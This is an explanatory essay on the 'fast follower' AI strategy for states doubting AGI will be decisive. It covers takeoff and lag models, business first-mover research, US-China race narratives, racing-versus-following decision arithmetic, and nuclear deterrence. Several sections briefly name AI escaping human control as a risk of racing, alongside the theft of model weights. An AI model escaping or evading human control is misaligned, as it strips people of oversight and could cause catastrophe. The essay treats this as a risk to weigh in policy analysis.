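# The fast-follower strategy for states that doubt AGI will be decisive

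## Frontier AI, takeoff and the idea of following

A fast follower plans to copy what leaders have shown to work, soon after them and at lower cost, instead of trying to be first. The term comes from business studies, where it describes a company that lets a rival open a market and then moves in. In AI policy, it describes a state that lets others pay for the most expensive discoveries and puts more of its own money into using AI. Such a state is usually betting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, will either come late or not settle the balance of power when it comes. Most writers on the subject have China in mind, but the reasoning applies to any state that does not own the best models.

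### Models, compute and the frontier

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, which engineers set through training rather than by hand. During training, the program attempts a task, such as predicting the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the next attempt is slightly better. Training a top model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires additional chips for as long as people use it.

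Compute means chips and computing time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research into stronger models, and research into safety. A chip used for one is unavailable for the others. Following appeals to a state with few chips largely because it can use them in factories and hospitals instead of repeating the leader's failed experiments. The follower still needs compute to train and run its own models.

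The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A lab can use a model internally for months before selling it, so anyone who compares only the products on sale may underestimate the leader.

### AGI and takeoff

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they include a claim about strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe a common definition which adds that reaching this point creates crucial strategic advantages for whoever gets there first. That addition is a prediction about world politics, and a state can doubt it while accepting the part about capability.

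Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved quickly toward earlier dates. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived, so a state that bets on a late date is going against the trend in forecasts.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last months (a fast takeoff) or many years (a slow one). The usual argument for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement,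 production and daily practice.

Gan's model shows how the loop produces acceleration. Let F be capability, on a scale from 0 (AI automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field). Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^½

where K is the laboratory's compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with models of capability F. The square root stands for diminishing returns: four times the compute only doubles the pace. Two things push the pace up anyway. Compute doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold between the bottom of the scale and the top. At full speed the whole takeoff lasts 18 months, and the first half of the scale uses up about 15 of them. Gan fitted the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism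 and do not predict a date.

### Lag and capability gap

Suppose two cars leave a town on the same road, one minute apart. In town both drive at 30 kilometres an hour, so they are half a kilometre apart. On the motorway both drive at 120, so they are two kilometres apart. The distance between them has quadrupled, but the second car still passes every signpost one minute after the first.

The minute corresponds to the lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The distance corresponds to the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. People often use the lag as a measure of the gap. This does little harm when progress is steady, but it can be badly misleading during a takeoff. In Gan's scenario, a follower only three months behind is still about halfway up the scale when the leader reaches the top.

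Gan adds a third quantity, catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop advancing and still remain ahead. It can exceed the lag because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through know-how that leaks from the leader, and less leaks as the gap closes. With a lag of six months, Gan's follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Economists call this leakage spillover. Gan calls it diffusion, a term that most writing on AI policy uses for the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy.

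### Where the idea comes from

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that the way to win a market was to enter it first. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identified three sources of this advantage. A pioneer can lead in technology, through patents or experience that lowers its costs; acquire scarce assets before rivals do; and win customers who would find it costly to switch. The paper also identified four advantages of entering later. Latecomers can free-ride on the pioneer's investment and wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want. A shift in technology may give them a way in, and the incumbent may be too inflexible to respond.

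The two later added a fourth source of pioneer advantage, network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it. Their handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), also cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's figures on the cost of copying, which are the best known. Imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and they duplicated 60 percent of those innovations within four years. Copying therefore saved them about a third, which is useful but much less than the word "copying" suggests.

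Earlier studies overstated how well pioneers do, because their databases left out companies that had failed and because successful companies tend to describe themselves as first. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used articles and books from the years when each market was forming. In the 36 product categories for which they could identify the first seller, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, and only 11 percent still led. The companies that led during a market's early growth had entered on average 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8 percent of them failed.

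That result is an uncertain basis for a national strategy. Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders because they were already winning when the market took off, so the leaders' low failure rate is weak evidence of an average follower's odds, and many followers must have failed too. Thirteen years is also not fast by AI standards.

Later studies found that first-mover advantage depends on conditions. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts several of them. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers thrive when both the market and the technology change slowly. In European mobile telephony, the pioneers of the second generation lost their edge in market share and profit when the third arrived. This evidence suggests that rapid technical change helps followers. In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*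 (2010), Lieberman advises that established firms, which already have factories and distribution, often do best to watch a market develop and enter as rapid growth begins. By then companies have usually converged on a "dominant design", a format that suits most customers at fairly low cost, and the follower has avoided the failed experiments that preceded it.

The parallel with a large industrial state has a weak point. In most of these markets, being ahead did not help the pioneer invent the next product sooner. Samsung comes closest to an exception because it reinvested the high early profits from each generation of memory chips and so entered the next generation first as well. Recursive self-improvement would be a much stronger version of that loop. A company that follows too late also loses only sales, whereas some strategists fear that AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic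 advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

### Four strategies that look similar

A state that stays out of AI development buys or rents AI systems that others make, which saves more money than following does, at least at first. But a follower keeps researchers, chips and engineering teams good enough to reproduce a breakthrough within months, while a state that has stayed out has no program of its own to speed up if it changes its mind.

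Racing from behind is hard to tell from following, because a racer and a follower may have the same lag at any moment. But a racer means to overtake the leader, so it has to fund unproven ideas on the same scale as the leader does. A country's spending is therefore better evidence of its strategy than its place in a ranking or what its executives announce. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI. But when Transformer published *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race narrative, in 2026, one of those companies, Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

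Leapfrogging means betting that the leader has chosen the wrong technical approach. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and argues that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, also thinks AGI needs a body. If they are right, the leader's head start will count for less, as the minicomputer company DEC's did when personal computers arrived. Meanwhile, the leapfrogger bears the costs and risks of pioneering, which a follower hopes to avoid.

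A state can also specialise in a niche, such as one component or one industrial use, and try to be the best in the world at it. Lieberman recommends something like this to small start-ups that cannot afford to serve a whole market. Specialising may earn a state money and bargaining power, but it does not provide a general-purpose model close to the frontier. Countries mix these strategies. China, for example, has laboratories that closely track American language models, and it also has scientists who think language models are a dead end.

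### Who leads in December 2026

On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January, but part of the increase comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to complex agent tasks. China's strength is the number of its labs. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts China's lag at up to nine months.

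### How Washington came to see a race

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

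At that stage the race had no particular goal. AGI became the goal after the release of ChatGPT, when three ideas spread together among officials: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The case for getting there first weakens if any of the three ideas is wrong. If AGI is far off, there is time to respond; if it arrives gradually, a rival can keep pace; and if it brings no lasting dominance, second place is tolerable.

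Under President Trump, the administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan rejected the idea of imminent AGI, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for market share, which nobody wins permanently. Sam Roggeveen argued in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the metaphor assumes a finish line, a winner and a loser without argument.

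Transformer's history comes from a writer who worked with other critics of the race story. It is stronger on who profited from that story than on whether it is false, and the story could be true even if people profited from it. China's approach to AI is better evidence against a two-sided race. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI, and Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that China is not at present racing towards AGI, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

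The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI with the spread of AI through the economy and sees no need to choose between them. Its evidence includes statements by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But a fast follower would also want strong models and might well talk about AGI, so such statements don't settle whether China is racing or following. A state that had decided to race would probably have to concentrate its scarce chips among a few developers, and Transformer's account finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so.

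## The case for following, premise by premise

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes how a large state might choose to follow. In Alexander's account, China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. Until then it accepts weaker models, but tries to keep the lag to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and stealing know-how. Meanwhile it builds the models it has into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the United States does. Alexander relied mostly on personal conversations, so the post is more useful as a description of the strategy than as proof that Beijing has adopted it.

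### Six premises

The strategy makes sense if six things are true.

1. AGI will come late, or it will not settle the balance of power. If it comes soon and does settle the balance, the follower has economised on the one contest that mattered.
2. Most of AI's value comes from using it. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees this belief behind China's preference for cheap models that it can export and that anyone can download. If the owner of the best model gets most of the profits, or makes most of the discoveries, the follower has invested in the wrong thing.
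3. Copying costs much less than inventing. The imitators in Mansfield's figures saved only about a third. If the saving on AI is small, the follower pays nearly the full price and still comes second.
4. The means of copying stay available. A follower needs chips, published research and some access to the leader's models. If the leader can cut these off, the follower has to do the research itself, from behind, and the lag grows.
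5. The follower can survive a lag. A lead can do harm without being decisive: a rival whose AI is a year ahead might break into power grids or capture an export market. If the damage is lasting, the money saved will not make up for it.
6. The follower can change course in time. If it cannot, it has to be right about AGI from the start.

A state does not need all of these to the same degree. The ability to change course protects a state that turns out to be wrong about AGI, so a state certain that AGI would never be decisive could do without it. A state that could change course within weeks could still follow while being quite unsure about AGI. But nothing makes up for losing the ability to copy, because a follower would then have to invent everything itself, more slowly than the leader.

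In Gan's model, copying alone can bring the follower level with the leader but never put it ahead. The essay *America First* adds that if Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, they could not simply take over when those models stopped improving.

The value of using AI depends on how capable the leader's models become. Alexander imagines an America whose GPT-7 answers questions in a data centre while China's GPT-6 runs factories and flies drones. China might well come out ahead in that world. But Alexander concedes that if the American model is superintelligent and the Chinese one is not, China's lead in drones and robots would look less impressive.

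### Late, or not decisive

Observers often say that China's leaders do not believe in AGI. That can mean they reject the claim that AGI is near or the claim that it is decisive, and the two positions lead to different policies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat these claims as separate assumptions behind the case for racing, and a state can reject either one and accept the other.

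A state that expects AGI to be decisive but late has reason to wait, and perhaps to race later. Waiting may even improve its chances. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute from about 2035, and then probably to pull ahead because of its factories and energy supply. On that forecast, AGI would be "late" for China if it arrived after China's chip industry had matured.

The problem is that AGI forecasts change faster than chip factories can be built. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the experts' median date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before. The wording of the question can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years. Some heads of leading AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years.

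A state that thinks AGI will not be decisive never has a reason to race. It may still spend heavily on AI, as it would on railways or power stations, but only as much as the returns justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody runs a "GDP race", because growth has no finish line and a country that falls behind may catch up.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues that AI has no threshold beyond which its owner becomes all-powerful, and that rivals can and will copy each advance. Armies are also slow to adopt new models. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model to prepare recent operations against Iran.

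A state that wrongly expects AGI to come late will probably get some warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should revise long timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. But a state may get no warning if it wrongly believes that a lead would not matter, since the clearest proof against that belief would be a rival using such a lead.

A third position is that AGI would be enormously powerful, and might decide a conflict if only one side had it, but that nobody could keep it to themselves for long. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues this way in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. Every other government learns from its success that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it, and China declares a national emergency and starts to race. Gwern asks what the United States would do with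 its lead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a licence, or enjoy very fast growth until the rival AGIs arrive. He doubts that any government would carry out the options that might preserve its monopoly. Graylin notes that the United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason why a small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They think well-resourced governments can at present steal the leader's model, and a rival that can do this need never fall 15 levels behind.

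A government that accepted these premises would take AGI very seriously and aim to have it soon after the leader. The strategy's weak point is the interval between the leader getting AGI and the follower getting it. The answer to Gwern's question is unpleasant if the leader turns out to be willing to attack, or if a takeoff carries it many levels further in that year.

### A decision example

The choice can be written as a small calculation. The numbers here are an illustration and not estimates of anything. Let

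- p be the chance that the lead proves decisive,
- q the chance that racing changes the outcome,
- V the stake, meaning what the state loses if a rival gains a decisive lead, and
- C the extra cost of racing compared with following.

Racing brings a benefit only if the lead is decisive and racing changes who holds it, so its expected benefit is p × q × V. Following is better when that is less than C, or in other words when

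p < C / (q × V)

The table gives the cost and the stake as percentages of one year's GDP.

| Extra cost of racing (C) | Chance that racing changes the outcome (q) | Stake (V) | Follow if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 400% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 400% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4,000% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 4,000% | 10% |

A cost of 20 percent is plausible, at least as an order of magnitude. Graylin puts American technology companies' AI investment at more than $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Matching that for three years would cost China roughly an eighth of one year's GDP, not counting the expense of catching up in chips.

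The state in the second row has only a one-in-twenty chance of changing the outcome, so it should follow even if it is almost sure that the lead will be decisive. Following is therefore poor evidence of what a government believes. Alexander infers from China's calm about a lag of one or two years that its leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that a great deal depends on this convenient inference, and that Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, does believe in superintelligence. That objection has a similar gap, because someone can believe in superintelligence and still follow because they lack chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy.

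A state reveals more by what it does when it gets a chance to improve its odds. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Graylin reports, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive, and that lacked only chips, would hardly turn them away. Beijing acted more like a government that expects a long contest and wants its own chip makers to survive it. Security fears may explain part of its behaviour, though. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), Chinese regulators had alleged that Nvidia could disable an earlier chip remotely.

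In the third row, multiplying the stake, V, by ten cuts the threshold from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. V is also the quantity governments are least able to measure. Four years of output might be a reasonable estimate of the loss from a long economic decline, but there is no agreed way to value national independence. Two governments could accept the same forecast of AGI and the same odds of winning and still make opposite choices, because one fears subjugation and the other fears lost exports.

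The argument in Washington is partly about this number. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan recalled the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that it would all be over if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. If the stakes are that high, even a tiny p justifies racing. Sheehan added that nuclear security experts find the scenario very hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

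### If the rival is racing too

The calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead describe a game between two states. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both get more if neither races than if both do.

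The two philosophers lower two of the payoffs. Racing together drops from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and racing alone drops from 4 to 3 because the lead may not prove decisive. A state now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it still gets 1 by joining in and 0 by holding back, which weakens the case for following a determined leader.

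Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that restraint by one state makes restraint by the other more likely. A fast follower can also question the payoff of zero, which fits a state that has stayed out and that the winner can dominate. A state that reproduces the leader's model within months may do much better.

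Graylin prefers a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch hares alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin sees the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting useful AI into factories, hospitals and foreign markets. On this view, following is appealing because China benefits from that AI whatever the United States does. But the analogy assumes that one country cannot build superintelligence alone. People who want to race think one could, and if they are right, following is much less safe.

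### Losses that cannot be undone

Multiplying probabilities by stakes works well for decisions a state makes many times, because good and bad luck even out. But a state can lose its independence only once, so governments do not treat grave dangers as small just because they are unlikely. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They advise planners to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way and to resist planning for comfortable futures. On this view, a government should not follow just because its estimate of p falls a few points below a threshold.

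Racing has irreversible dangers of its own, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list AI that escapes human control, misuse of AGI by whoever holds it, and preventive war by a rival that fears defeat. They add that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. To include such dangers in the example, let r be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, and L the loss if it happens. Following is then better when

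p < (C + r × L) / (q × V)

In the third row of the table, the stake is 4,000 percent of GDP and the threshold was 2.5 percent. If a catastrophe would cost as much as domination, and racing makes one five percentage points more likely, the threshold rises to 27.5 percent. With stakes this large, the money hardly matters, and the choice depends mainly on whether racing raises the chance of a catastrophe more than it lowers the chance of domination.

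The strength of this reply depends on the figure for r. If the leader is racing regardless, it may already be causing most of the danger, and a second racer may add little, which would make r small. If r is half a percentage point, the threshold is only 5 percent. A government might also fear defeat by a rival more than a disaster that strikes everyone.

Caution is not a conclusive reason to race, though, because a state can prepare for a danger without racing towards it. Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans and the capacity to adapt, and a follower can have both if it keeps the option to speed up. A state with little chance of changing the outcome also gains little protection by racing, however terrible defeat would be.

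### Gwern's account of China

The best-known description of China as a fast follower is a long comment Gwern wrote in November 2024, in reply to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. That article criticised the US congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI, because the commission's 793-page report contained no evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Larks (2024) reprinted most of Gwern's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

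Gwern drew on a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just visited Beijing and Shanghai. In Gwern's summary, Chinese science rewards incremental work and discourages daring leaps, but it is superb at following up once the government sets a clear target. China's leaders felt a "quiet confidence" that they could catch up a few years after any important breakthrough. They would let the Americans spend fortunes chasing AGI and get the historical credit, then make money by producing the results cheaply and on a huge scale, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

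Hsu's own account was rather different from Gwern's. A commenter under Larks's post called Gwern a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the podcast. Hsu said the people he met were confident that China would get its AI training done and not fall far behind in the race for AGI. They described national plans for chips, data centres and power. He later clarified that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, although few people at the top of government expected a technological singularity. Hsu describes a much more active follower than Gwern does, one that is paying for the means to keep up.

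Gwern's essay *The State of Chinese AI*, also from November 2024, is gloomier about China. It presents an "extreme bear case" in which Chinese laboratories chase "Western taillights" because copying carries little risk. In this scenario, China has plenty of smuggled chips, but they are scattered in lots too small for one very large training run, and investors and founders are afraid to gamble. China therefore stays "just 6 months behind" indefinitely, and catching up becomes harder as training runs grow. China follows because it cannot lead, whereas in the comment it chooses to follow out of confidence. Gwern did not hold the bear case very firmly, and noted that he knew no Mandarin.

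He gave readers three ways to check it. After 6 months, they should ask where the result everyone was rushing to imitate had come from; after 12 months, whether China had the world's best AI data centre; and after 18 months, whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better.

The first check counted against his view within two months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that, according to ChinaTalk, made many people in Silicon Valley reconsider their bets on ever-larger training runs. The other two checks have supported his view. Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's total compute, and in December 2026 American models still filled the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index.

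*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused Gwern and other forecasters of consistently underestimating China and not admitting it. Some of the claims it quoted have aged badly, including one that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Obsolete article, granted that part of Gwern's comment had not held up well, but replied that R1 had not advanced the absolute frontier. Another commenter said that everyone had expected China to be a fast follower. The post's author thought China had obviously caught up, but the rankings of December 2026 do not support that.

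Gwern's larger mistake was to think that cheap open models would be good for only some things and would struggle to find uses across the economy. By the end of 2025, ChinaTalk was describing Chinese open models as driving a boom in Silicon Valley start-ups. Graylin reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Developers on OpenRouter probably care more about price than most users do. Even so, Chinese companies won many users without having the best model, which supports the fast-follower strategy.

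Some fast followers dislike the role. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in November 2024 that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that unless this changed China would "always be only a follower". Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows Liang was still devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety and security.

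Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, suggests that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and imagine a sudden intelligence explosion in software, while Chinese scientists, who have few chips but a strong robotics industry, expect AGI to come slowly, through robots. If Qian is right, China's doubts about a sudden breakthrough may come partly from its chip shortage and could fade as the shortage eases.

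## Whether AGI would give its first owner decisive power

How much a state stands to lose by coming second depends on what the owner of the first AGI could do to everyone else. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

World domination is a very high bar for decisive power. A leader in AGI could fall well short of it and still seize a disputed island, black out a rival's cities or take over its export markets. So even if AGI would not bring world domination, a follower may not be safe. It has to consider how much damage the leader could do before the follower caught up, and whether it could repair that damage afterwards.

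### The case for decisive power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but doubt, the usual argument that AGI would give its first owner decisive power. According to this argument, AGI could do most or all human work, and large groups of AGI systems would speed up science, economic growth and decision-making. The owner's economic and technological superiority would then lead to military superiority.

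In the boldest version of the claim that AGI would give its first owner decisive power, billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than any human, work on weapons day and night. A century of military progress might then take less than ten years. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles could have tanks within a couple of years and nuclear weapons a couple of years later.

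The Gulf War of 1991 suggests how much a lead in military technology might matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If AI made military research ten times faster, a lead in AI of two or three years would produce a similar technological gap.

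In a fast takeoff, a lead of months might be enough to give the leader decisive power. The leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down an enemy's forces before building any new weapons. Proponents think even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors. Growth would also compound, so the leader's economy might eventually dwarf its rivals'.

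The Gulf War comparison leaves out several differences, though. The coalition had built its weapons and trained its soldiers long before the fighting started, whereas the owner of a new AGI would at first mostly have designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and it could not have copied the coalition's technology in a few months.

### Turning ideas into armies

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues against the idea that AGI would give its first owner decisive power in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AGI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, set up production and make thousands of small decisions about how the armed forces would use it. More intelligence does not stop people from disagreeing about those decisions or hiding information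 from each other. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains would go to whichever country reorganised its defence industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar doubts from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a state is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has improved slowly. This argument is more encouraging for China, which has the factories to build them, than for a follower with little industry.

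One reply is that some weapons, such as hacking tools, don't need factories and can be sent over existing networks. Fearon concedes that if one side could fix every vulnerability in its own systems while disabling the other's command and communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Another reply is that slow factories hold up the follower too. Delay helps the follower only if it gets AGI before the leader finishes rearming. Suppose the leader needs four years to transform its army with AGI, and the follower gets AGI nine months after the leader. The follower can then start rearming more than three years before the leader finishes. But if the leader needs only six months, it finishes before the follower starts. Delay therefore supports the fast-follower strategy only if AI takes much longer to change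 an army than the follower takes to catch up.

### Leaks and small leads

The follower's chance of catching up in time depends partly on how well the leader keeps its secrets, because a state that steals the leader's model files gets the finished product without paying for the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels. A company at the highest level can hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five is a substantial challenge, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to achieve it.

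But security may improve, perhaps with the help of AI that finds and repairs weaknesses faster than people can. A thief also needs the chips to run the stolen model and the skill to improve it. Without both, the copy soon goes out of date, perhaps within weeks if progress is very fast.

The two philosophers argue that a state at level 30 cannot easily dominate one at level 29, but this helps a follower only if leads stay small. They give a reason to expect small leads. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the one before, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

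The obvious objection is recursive self-improvement. If better AI finds more efficient ways to train the next AI, the leader may advance many levels while its rival advances one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This gives the leader a good reason to hesitate, but it doesn't help the follower, which would be harmed along with everyone else if the leader lost control.

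A state that saw defeat coming could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. That possibility might make the leader more cautious. But a follower that relies on it accepts a risk of war to avoid the cost of racing, and data centres may become much better protected.

### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a state that AGI had made enormously rich could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

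He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government generally cares more about its own survival than its enemy cares about removing it.

To escape this logic, the leader would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or intercept nearly all of them after launch. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hitting them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

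The defender can multiply decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, it could move its missile submarines into a large inland lake, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China. Even against a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use.

Believers in decisive power can object that this argument judges an unimaginable technology by present-day engineering. Fearon replies that if AGI may have any power that physics allows, the only rational course is to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a machine. His reply rules out the more extreme scenarios as a reason to race, but it is less effective against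 the possibility that AGI would merely make a first strike against today's nuclear deployments more likely to succeed. Fearon accepts that this could happen, but he expects the threatened state to restore its deterrent, perhaps through a costly and dangerous arms race.

The follower would be in most danger while it was still making those changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI-based intelligence could reveal where warheads and submarines are, and that even the impression that it could do so might weaken deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, right or wrong. A leader who wrongly thought their state could disarm its rival might try to do so.

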